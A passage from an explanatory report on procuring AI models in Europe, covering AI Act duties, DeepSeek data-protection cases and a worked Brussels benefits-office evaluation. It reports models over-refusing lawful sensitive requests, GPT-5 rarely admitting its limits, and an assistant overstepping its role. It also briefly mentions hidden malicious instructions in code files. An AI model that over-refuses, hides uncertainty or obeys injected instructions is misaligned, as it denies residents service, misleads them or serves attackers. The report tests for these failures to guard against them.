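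| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

*Grades from AIAL, where A+ is the best and F the worst.*

The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) dated its summary for Apertus 1.5 a week before the model's release. Because Apertus is fully open, a buyer who finds the summary vague can look up the answer. GPT-6 Astra's summary matters more to its buyers because OpenAI releases neither the weights nor the data, yet AIAL rates that summary as much less useful than Apertus's. AIAL gives DeepSeek the same grade as OpenAI for usefulness and a lower one for transparency.

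All seven A+ grades for usefulness went to small or publicly backed developers, and no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C. AIAL found vague and incomplete answers across the collection and had trouble finding many of the summaries. The large developers could reply that the Act requires only a summary and that a list of their sources would help competitors. The grades also reflect one group's criteria, which give weight to the needs of copyright holders, and a model with a well-written summary may still perform poorly in a language such as Portuguese.

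AIAL lists another 46 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. It calls this analysis preliminary. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi appear in neither list, so a buyer would have to ask those companies. AIAL cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

### Data that suit the place

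For high-risk systems, the Act comes close to requiring that a system fit the place and purpose it is used for. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

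If the Portuguese company had trained its ranking tool on Brazilian applications, it would have to show that they suit hiring in Lisbon. Job titles and qualifications differ between the countries, so a good applicant could rank low because the tool had rarely seen their Portuguese diploma. The functional setting matters too, since data from recruiting software engineers may be a poor basis for ranking applicants for bus-driving jobs.

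It is less clear how far the rule covers the pretraining of another company's model. The builder can control the applications it uses to train or test its own tool, but it can't inspect the trillions of tokens in OpenAI's pretraining data. Article 10 requires data that suit the setting only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", which gives the builder some leeway. The safest course is probably to test the finished tool on local applications and keep the results, which a regulator could at least examine.

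The Act's idea of bias is also narrower than the one in this reference. Builders must look for bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. This clearly covers a tool that ranks women below men with the same experience, but probably not a model that describes China's government more favourably in Chinese than in other languages, unless this affects someone's rights.

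To find discrimination, a tester may need to know applicants' ethnicity, religion or health, but European law normally restricts the use of such data. The omnibus lets builders and users of AI systems process these data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that invented or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. They must also keep the real data from other parties and delete them afterwards. The employment office should therefore start with a paired test on invented applications, changing only the name or the gender. If it still needs real data, sending them to an outside company's model could break the condition on sharing.

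### When a buyer becomes a provider

A buyer can take on a provider's duties in two ways, by retraining a model heavily or by changing what a system is for.

The Act doesn't define how much retraining creates a new model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. It then has to document only its own changes and new data. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

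A common rule of thumb makes the threshold easy to estimate:

Computing ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

AI Singapore made SEA-LION version 3 by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on another 200 billion tokens, which took about 9.6 × 10²¹ calculations. Meta had trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, so the extra training used little more than 1% of the original computation.

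If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 200 billion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²² operations, well over the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²². A company therefore has good reason to ask how its base model was made, because it could exceed the threshold only because it didn't know.

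The amount of computing used to retrain a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1 showed that a little retraining can remove many political refusals. A reseller could reverse a model's political leanings while staying far below the computing threshold, and would then not have to publish a summary of what it had done. Buyers of retrained models have to get this information by contract.

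Changing a system's purpose is the easier way to become a provider by accident. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the Lisbon office buys a chatbot to draft letters, and a manager starts using it to rank applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the office would take on the builder's duties, including those on data.

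The original supplier must then help by sharing documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers have a reason to put that statement in their terms, so a buyer should check for it before using a tool for a new purpose. As of June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

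Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its builder on what information and help they will provide. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even when anyone can download them. It is hard to see how a small company in Porto that downloads Qwen would get such an agreement, since Alibaba may never know the company exists.

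### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

European authorities have acted against DeepSeek under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. Their complaints concern the service and the data it collects, not the quality of the model's answers.

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante found the reply wholly inadequate. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

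Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek's transfer of personal data to China. The GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU only if they will have protection equivalent to the EU's. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek hadn't shown this, given the Chinese authorities' wide powers to obtain data from companies. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet the requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German stores. When it did none of these, she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June.

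The Italian order binds DeepSeek until the Garante or a court lifts it, whereas Kamp's report obliged Apple and Google to review the apps but left the decision to them. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers may be false, but this did not settle the data protection issues. DeepSeek may have changed its practices since 2025, so an employer should ask its national data protection authority for the current position before letting staff use the app. The EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

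None of this makes it illegal to run DeepSeek's weights in Europe.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts go | Main data-protection question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek's servers, including in China | Is the transfer lawful? |
| The weights on a European cloud service | The cloud company's servers | What may the cloud company do with the data? |
| The weights on the buyer's own servers | Nowhere else | Is the buyer's own use lawful? |

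A hospital that runs the weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing, which removes the problem Kamp identified. It still has to comply with the GDPR, for example by limiting which staff can enter patients' records. It should also consider how DeepSeek obtained its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in December 2024 that organisations deploying another company's model should make an appropriate check on whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully. That check will be difficult with a summary that AIAL grades D+.

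A buyer has to test a model's answers separately from its data protection. Running DeepSeek on a server in Lisbon wouldn't remove its political refusals, and an app with excellent privacy could still give poor answers about Portuguese law.

### Contract clauses for public buyers

Public bodies can ask for more than the Act gives them. A group of procurement experts supported by the Commission has written voluntary model contract clauses for buying AI, which it updated in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. A buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover matters such as price and liability.

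The high-risk version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier must use data that suit the intended purpose and setting, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must also cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions. The annexes have space to describe the intended use, the datasets and the required accuracy.

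These clauses are especially useful during the delay. The Lisbon office can't rely on Article 10 until at least December 2027, but a contract signed now could require the same standard of data from the first day. In the annexes, the office could specify applications written in European Portuguese, set a maximum difference between the rankings of matched men and women, and demand a new test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

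The clauses barely cover political slant or the values of a general-purpose model, so a broadcaster or a school would need to add its own terms, perhaps borrowing questions from M-26-04.

Suppliers can promise only what they can find out. If OpenAI won't tell the Portuguese company how it filtered its text, the company will either refuse to sign a clause requiring that information or make a promise it can't keep. A small city has little power to change OpenAI's mind, but it can still insist on results the supplier can measure, such as how the finished tool ranks 500 Portuguese applications, and on the right to end the contract if the tool fails.

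## How an organisation can choose: criteria, tests and a worked example

Before a buyer can write results into a contract, it has to decide which results matter and how to measure them. It can do this work in seven steps: describe the use, rule out models it can't use, read the documents, test the exact product, score the remaining models, agree the contract, and test again after each update.

Published guidance covers parts of how to choose a model. The GovAI Coalition's *Buyer's Guide to Enterprise Generative AI Tools* advises government agencies to weigh cost, capability, data security and access controls against their own needs. Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned company, recommends that public authorities write their own benchmarks, because a model that scores well on general benchmarks isn't necessarily suitable for administrative work.

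This invented example shows how the steps fit together. A benefits office in Brussels receives 40,000 questions a year from residents and wants a chatbot to answer them in French and Dutch. It is considering a leading closed model and two models it would run on its own servers, a Chinese open-weight model and a fully open European one. The test results and scores are also invented and don't describe any real model.

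### Describe the use and who it affects

The office starts with one page on what the chatbot will do, what it won't do, and who suffers if it is wrong. The chatbot will explain the rules and point people to the right form, but it won't decide claims. This limit also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act treats software that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits as high-risk.

Failing to list what the chatbot won't do can cause problems later. Govt.nz's *Lessons unlocked* describes a pilot in which the New Zealand government's assistant sometimes tried to fill in forms or work out whether users were eligible, which confused people and duplicated tools that agencies already had.

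The people affected are mostly residents typing short questions on a phone. For many of them, French or Dutch is a second language, and some have run out of money for the month. The worst likely outcomes are that someone misses a deadline or never claims a payment they are owed. A model that writes well but gets deadlines wrong is unsuitable here.

### Rule out what the office cannot use

An exclusion rule should cover only weaknesses that would make the office reject a model at any price. If the office would accept a weakness in return for a lower price, it should count that weakness in the scores instead.

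| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Written advice from the office's lawyer and data-protection officer | A ban covers the product, or the supplier won't sign a data-processing agreement |
| Data location | A list of servers, subcontractors and support staff who can see residents' questions | Personal data leave the EU without a lawful basis |
| Licence | The licence for the exact version | It forbids the use, or the developer can withdraw it for a copy already installed |
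| Language | Fifty trial questions in each language, read by native speakers | Fewer than 40 usable answers in either language |

The language rule is strict because Belgian law entitles Brussels residents to an answer in French or Dutch. Excellent French can't make up for unusable Dutch, even if the average of the two scores looks acceptable.

The Chinese model needs a careful legal check. Since December 2025 Belgium has prohibited federal employees from using DeepSeek's applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Belgium*. The Brussels Times' *City of Ghent bans its staff from using Grok and Deepseek AI* reports that Ghent has blocked both DeepSeek and the American Grok on work devices and its secure network. These rules don't bind an office that is neither federal nor in Ghent, and both concern applications, while the office would run downloaded weights. Its lawyer should still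 get written confirmation from the authority that oversees the office.

All three candidates pass, though the closed model does so only if the supplier runs it in a European data centre. From then on, the office must compare the version hosted there with the other two models, even if the developer offers a newer one elsewhere.

### Read the documents before testing

The office asks each supplier for the exact version, the base model, the system prompt, the filters, the planned retirement date and any tests in French and Dutch. It can reuse the questions in the American memorandum M-26-04 and read the training-content summaries that European law requires.

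A supplier fails this step if it can't identify the version or the base model, because the office then wouldn't know what it had tested. Other gaps are less serious and mainly show where more testing is needed. For example, if a training summary doesn't mention Belgian sources, the office needs more test questions about Belgian law.

### Test the product residents will use

The tests have to use the same weights, system prompt, filters and search system that residents will use. They should also use the same temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier results, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this can change the average score and even make it less precise.

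The office sets a minimum for each criterion before it sees any answers.

| Criterion | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on local rules | A lawyer's marks on 300 questions | More than 2% of answers could cost a resident money or a deadline |
| Equal service | The same 300 questions in French and Dutch | A statistically significant gap of five points or more |
| Right country | Sixty questions in each language that name no country | More than two answers apply another country's rules without warning |
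| Sensitive requests | 71 lawful sensitive requests and 71 routine ones | The model refuses or deflects more than 10% of the sensitive ones |
| Natural writing | Native speakers' marks, without model names | They would rewrite more than a fifth of the answers |
| Control and openness | Documents, licence and draft contract | The version can change without notice |
| Cost | The full bill for a month of typical traffic, including staff, servers and any token premium | It exceeds the budget |

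**Staff ask the model the same questions in both languages.** They take real questions from old letters and emails, remove personal details, and have native speakers write each one naturally in both languages, because a literal translation could make one version harder to understand. This test measures practical quality. An office whose work touched on politics would also compare the slant of the answers, since political answers often differ between languages.

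The mix of questions should match what residents ask. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, using questions from each subject area of Portugal's public-services portal. The portal couldn't answer 21 of the 146 questions, such as how to claim a refund for a tarot reading. The right response to those is to say that the service has no answer.

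A model can help with a first draft of the questions. In *OpenGovCorpus*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues generated 7,500 question-and-answer pairs from British government pages. Questions drafted this way tend to follow the wording of the official page, but residents often don't know the official name of the benefit they need.

To test the models on local law, a lawyer lists the key facts each answer should contain, then marks the answers without knowing which model produced them. It helps to separate harmless omissions, such as an office's opening hours, from dangerous errors, such as a wrong appeal deadline that could cause a family to lose its benefit.

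**Questions with the country omitted.** A mother in Brussels with one child asks in French whether she can get child benefit. Brussels pays it from the first child, but France's main family allowance generally starts with the second, so a model that assumed she lived in France could wrongly tell her she isn't eligible. It might also tell a Dutch speaker that payments are quarterly, as in the Netherlands, when Brussels pays monthly.

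Wang and Suresh tested this only in English and Chinese, so the office has to check French and Dutch itself. They cite a 2026 report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. The office can mark the model's answers with *WildSEEK*'s rule against unstated American assumptions, adapted to cover unstated assumptions about France and the Netherlands instead.

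**Legitimate but sensitive requests.** Residents ask a benefits office about painful or controversial things. A woman leaving a violent partner wants her payments sent to a new account. A man who has worked without declaring it wants to correct his record. A Uyghur refugee needs help explaining why she can't get family documents from China, and a tenants' group wants to know how to petition against a cut in benefits. All of these requests deserve an answer, and the last two involve subjects some models avoid.

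Markers should count deflections and missing facts as well as open refusals. They also need to look for inappropriate or harmful answers. When Govt.nz tested how models handled violence and aggression, some responded inappropriately and even encouraged harmful actions. Govt.nz tried seven models from several developers and took only Gemini and Claude Sonnet into extensive testing.

**Native-speaker review.** The two readers for each language should come from Belgium, because a reader in Paris might not notice that an answer uses the name used in France for a service that has a different name in Brussels.

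### How many questions are enough

Suppose the office wants to know whether a model refuses sensitive requests more often than routine ones. The number of prompts it needs in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true refusal rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). For rates of 14% and 34%, the ones the Oversight Board found for permissive and restrictive countries, the answer is 71 independent prompts per group.

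Detecting smaller gaps takes far more prompts. Telling 14% from 24% takes about 241 prompts per group, and telling 14% from 20% takes about 615. A small buyer can find a large problem with a modest test but is unlikely to be able to rank two good models.

A model can also pass a test without a single failure and still make harmful errors. If 1% of its answers were harmful, it would have about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a harmful error. A clean result on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate near 1%, which for this office would mean 400 harmful answers a year. When a test finds no harmful errors, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of answers tested, so 100 clean answers allow a rate of about 3%.

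**Why repeats don't replace new prompts.** It is tempting to reach 70 answers by running 14 prompts five times each. But answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and if a model refuses a question about petitions once, it will probably refuse again. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard correction from survey research:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1),

where k is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five runs and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so the 70 answers carry about as much information as 17 independent ones.

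Miller calculates how much repeating questions helps on a test whose questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Running every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Repeats are still useful for finding out whether two residents who ask the same question would get different answers.

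The French and Dutch versions of a question aren't independent either. The office has 600 answers per model, but only 300 separate problems. Miller studied a mathematics test of 250 problems, each translated into ten languages, and found that treating every version as a new question made the margin of error look about half its true size.

**Comparing answers question by question** can reveal a difference between languages that the total scores alone don't show. Suppose the European model answers 270 of the 300 questions correctly in French and 255 in Dutch. If those scores came from two separate samples, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. But the office asked the same questions in both languages, and the model got 24 right only in French and nine right only in Dutch. If it were equally good in both languages, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the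 time, so the model is probably worse in Dutch.

Even then, the scores only measure accuracy on these 300 questions, and the office wants to know how well a model will answer next year's. *New Report*, from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions, which is harder to estimate. If the 300 are a fair sample of such questions, the Dutch score of 85% could be off by about four percentage points either way.

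Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Comparing three models in pairs on five tests takes 15 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 54%. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this.

### Repairing a partial misfit

A model that fails one test may be easy to fix, depending on why it failed.

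| Remedy | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assumed country, tone, when to send people to staff | Missing knowledge, weak Dutch, a provider's filter |
| Retrieval of local documents | Missing or outdated facts, lack of sources | Errors in the documents, many trained refusals |
| Further training | Style, official vocabulary, weak language, some refusals | Benefit amounts that change every year; closed models, unless the provider offers training |
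| A second model | One weak language or task | Errors that both models make |

The office's closed model applied French or Dutch national rules in its answers to 20 of the 120 questions that named no country. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that residents live in Brussels cut this to one. Govt.nz reports that better prompts improved its models' performance by 77% to 115%, but doesn't explain how it measured performance. Prompts can also influence values. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that using software to search for the best wording may be a more systematic way to adapt open-weight models than writing prompts by hand.

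In retrieval, a search system finds relevant pages and gives them to the model with the question. It suits facts that change, such as payment rates, because staff can update a page without changing the model. The office's European model did worse in Dutch partly because the search system kept returning French pages. Adding the Dutch versions narrowed the gap from five points to two.

Branco and colleagues' Portuguese results allow a rough comparison of retrieval with further training. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 5.

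| System | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 2.54 | 3.29 |
| Llama with further training in Portuguese (Gervásio) | 2.56 | 3.53 |
| Gervásio with retrieval | 2.84 | 4.14 |

*Scores for direct questions, from Branco and colleagues.*

Retrieval raised scores more than further training did at both model sizes. The larger system with retrieval slightly beat the commercial chatbot on the government's own portal, which scored 4.02. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the researchers built the larger Gervásio, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. The winning system refused 6% of the legitimate questions because it wrongly classified them as off-topic.

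The quality of a retrieval system's answers depends on the pages it finds. Govt.nz's assistant sometimes used outdated material when better pages existed, because nobody had set rules about which sources to trust. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the British government's chatbot addresses this by ranking current and authoritative pages higher. When the official guidance doesn't fully cover a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer.

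Further training suits problems of style or language that documents cannot solve. The subject matter of the examples may matter more than their language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on English text about Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese cultural tasks than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. The office might therefore gain little from Dutch examples about life in Amsterdam. Further training can also damage the model's other abilities, so the office has to run the full set of tests afterwards.

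A second model could answer the Dutch questions or check the first model's answers. The office would then have to test both models and the program that decides which model gets each question.

The Chinese model's problem was harder to fix. It refused or deflected 12 of the 71 sensitive requests, mostly those about China or petitions, but only one routine request. A clearer system prompt reduced the 12 to nine, still above the 10% limit. Perplexity's work on DeepSeek-R1 suggests retraining could remove more of these refusals, but the office has no staff to do it. A real closed or European model could fail this test in the same way, since several American models refused many of the Oversight Board's requests.

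### What Amsterdam found

Amsterdam has documented a comparison of the same three kinds of model. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested more than 30 models in Dutch for the city. They began by asking nine internal experts which qualities mattered, then interviewed 18 staff and surveyed 429 users of the city's chatbot.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Admitting limits | Summarising |
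|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B (Chinese, open-weight) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss, fully open) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

*Ratings from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), from Samson and colleagues.*

No model was best at everything. GPT-5 scored highest for factual accuracy but lowest for indicating when it could not answer reliably. It did this properly in only 14% of the test's 530 prompts, which included false premises and questions about recent events, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. This matters for a benefits office because residents may act on a confident wrong answer.

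Developers have since replaced the models rated here, and the researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest level, which may have hurt GPT-5 more than some others. They also machine-translated the questions on factual accuracy from English. Samson and colleagues recommend using the results to make a shortlist and then testing models on the actual task. They rated political bias and knowledge of Dutch culture as lower priorities for this first version, so a city that cared about either would need more tests.

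### Score what remains

The office multiplies each score by a weight that it chose before testing, and adds the results:

Total = Σ weight × score.

| Criterion | Weight | Closed model | Chinese open-weight model | Fully open European model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on local rules | 30% | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Quality in the weaker language | 15% | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Sensitive requests | 20% | 8 | 5 | 8 |
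| Natural writing | 15% | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Control and openness | 10% | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Cost | 10% | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | 100% | **7.9** | **6.9** | **7.4** |
| Meets every minimum? | | Yes | No | Yes |

*Illustrative scores out of 10, after repairs. The country test is pass or fail.*

The Chinese model is excluded because it fell below a minimum score, and it would be excluded even if it had the highest total. Without this rule, a model's low cost could make up for turning away refugees.

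The closed model leads the European one by only half a point, too little to settle the choice, so the office checks how much the result depends on its weights. If it raised the weight for control and openness from 10% to above about 17%, and reduced the others in proportion, the European model would win. The office decides that accuracy matters more to residents than being able to keep and inspect the model, so it chooses the closed model and keeps the tested European one as a fallback. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises governments to spread their dependence across several suppliers.

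### If the office wants code instead

Now suppose the office wants a model to help its six programmers maintain internal software. The programmers can work with invented records, so the data-location rule is easier to meet. Residents never see the answers, so the model's French and Dutch hardly matter, and its refusals about petitions don't matter at all. The office needs code that passes its tests and has no security holes, and a model that doesn't follow malicious instructions hidden in a file.

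| Criterion | Weight | Closed model | Chinese open-weight model | Fully open European model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the office's tests | 50% | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Security | 20% | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Control and openness | 10% | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Cost | 20% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | 100% | **7.3** | **7.9** | **6.0** |

*Illustrative scores out of 10.*

The Chinese model now ranks first. Coding tools can use many tokens, so running a model on the office's own server saves more money here than it did for short answers to residents. If the programmers wanted to hand over tasks that take a day or more, the closed model's advantage might grow enough to justify its price.

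The office could use both models, one for each job. It would have to make sure that nobody connects the coding model to the residents' chatbot just because that model is already installed and costs nothing extra.

### Put the results in the contract

Many public contracts for AI contain little about how the product should behave. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of their provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

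The Brussels office attaches its minimums and a sample of its questions to the contract, and keeps the rest of the questions secret so that the supplier can't tune the product to them. Other terms cover:

- the exact version, with 30 days to test any replacement beside the old one
- notice of changes to the system prompt, filters or search system
- a way to return to the previous version, and a named person to call when something goes wrong
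- the right to withhold payment or leave if the product falls below a minimum and the supplier doesn't fix it.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Evaluation tips* also recommends that the contract include plans for reversing an update and handling incidents. Vought advises American agencies to state that the requirements are material to payment, so that a supplier's refusal to correct a failure can justify ending the contract.

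Some suppliers sell a dedicated copy of a model, whose version doesn't change unexpectedly. Lu and colleagues note that this can cost less than paying per request when use is heavy, but more when it is light. With 40,000 questions a year, the office would probably pay more for a dedicated copy than it would per request, in return for the stability.

If the organisation had chosen the European model, it would control which version it used but also have to run the service itself. Branco and colleagues needed ten graphics processors to serve 100 simultaneous users with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the slowest 5% of replies still took about half a minute or longer.

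### Test again after every update

The office should run the full set of tests on a new version of the model, a new base model or a quantised copy. After a smaller change, such as an edited system prompt, it can run a fixed sample of about 100 questions, including every question that has produced a serious error. It should also rerun the questions about payment rates whenever those rates change, because an old page left in the search system can produce a wrong answer even if the model has not changed.

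The average score isn't enough to approve an update. Suppose a new version corrects 20 of the old version's mistakes and makes 12 new ones. It has improved overall, but if three of the new mistakes are wrong appeal deadlines, the office should refuse the update until the supplier fixes them. The Government Digital Service applies a similar rule to GOV.UK Chat, where each change should improve at least one of six criteria, such as factual accuracy or reliability, without making any of the others worse.

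Testing continues after the public starts using the product. GOV.UK Chat's developers combine automated tests with expert review of conversations and live monitoring that flags possible problems for a person to check. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The Brussels office could have staff read 50 random conversations a month in each language and add any new kinds of mistake they find to the test set.

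### Is this too much work for a small buyer?

The full test would produce 1,800 answers from three models. Marking them at two minutes each would take 60 hours, and a lawyer spending ten minutes on each of the 300 reference answers would add 50 hours. The total of 110 hours, or about three weeks of work, is reasonable for a service that answers 40,000 questions a year, but a village council or a small charity may not have the time.

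Small buyers can test in stages. A first round of thirty well-chosen questions takes an afternoon, and if a model gives five dangerous answers, the buyer can reject it without further testing. That round could be enough for a charity that wants help rewording its newsletter. Organisations should ask more questions where an error could do more harm. One that lacks the resources to test a chatbot on legal deadlines would do better to have the chatbot link to the official page and leave the advice to staff.

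Buyers can also share the work. The 19 municipalities of Brussels, for example, could write one set of questions and divide up the marking. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that organisations contributing a dataset will receive comparative results for leading models. The programme's first tasks involve images, so it can't yet help a benefits office. Sharing tests is safer than sharing a whole contract, because joint purchasing can commit many governments to the same poor terms, as the Federation of American Scientists warns.

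### Do weighted scores hide value judgements?

A total such as 7.9 is partly subjective, because someone chose to weight accuracy at 30% and openness at 10%. Even people in the same organisation disagree about such weights. In Amsterdam, the experts rated inclusion highest, while the chatbot's users rated quality and factual accuracy far above inclusion and sustainability. Staff also told the researchers that seeing raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-scoring model, even if another would work as well and match the city's values better.

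Amsterdam published separate ratings with no overall total, so each team can make its own trade-offs. This suits a city with many projects. An office that has to buy one product must still combine the ratings. If it does so in a meeting without written weights, it makes the same value judgements that the weights would have recorded, but nobody can check them afterwards.

Weights do less harm when the office sets them before testing and publishes them with the separate scores and the weighting at which a different model would win. Anyone who would give openness 20% can then see that the European model would have been their choice. Minimums protect small groups, such as Dutch speakers or refugees, whose interests could count for too little in a weighted average. The office's managers should set and sign off the weights after asking residents what matters to them. The engineers who run the tests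 have no mandate to decide how much accuracy the public should give up for independence from a supplier.
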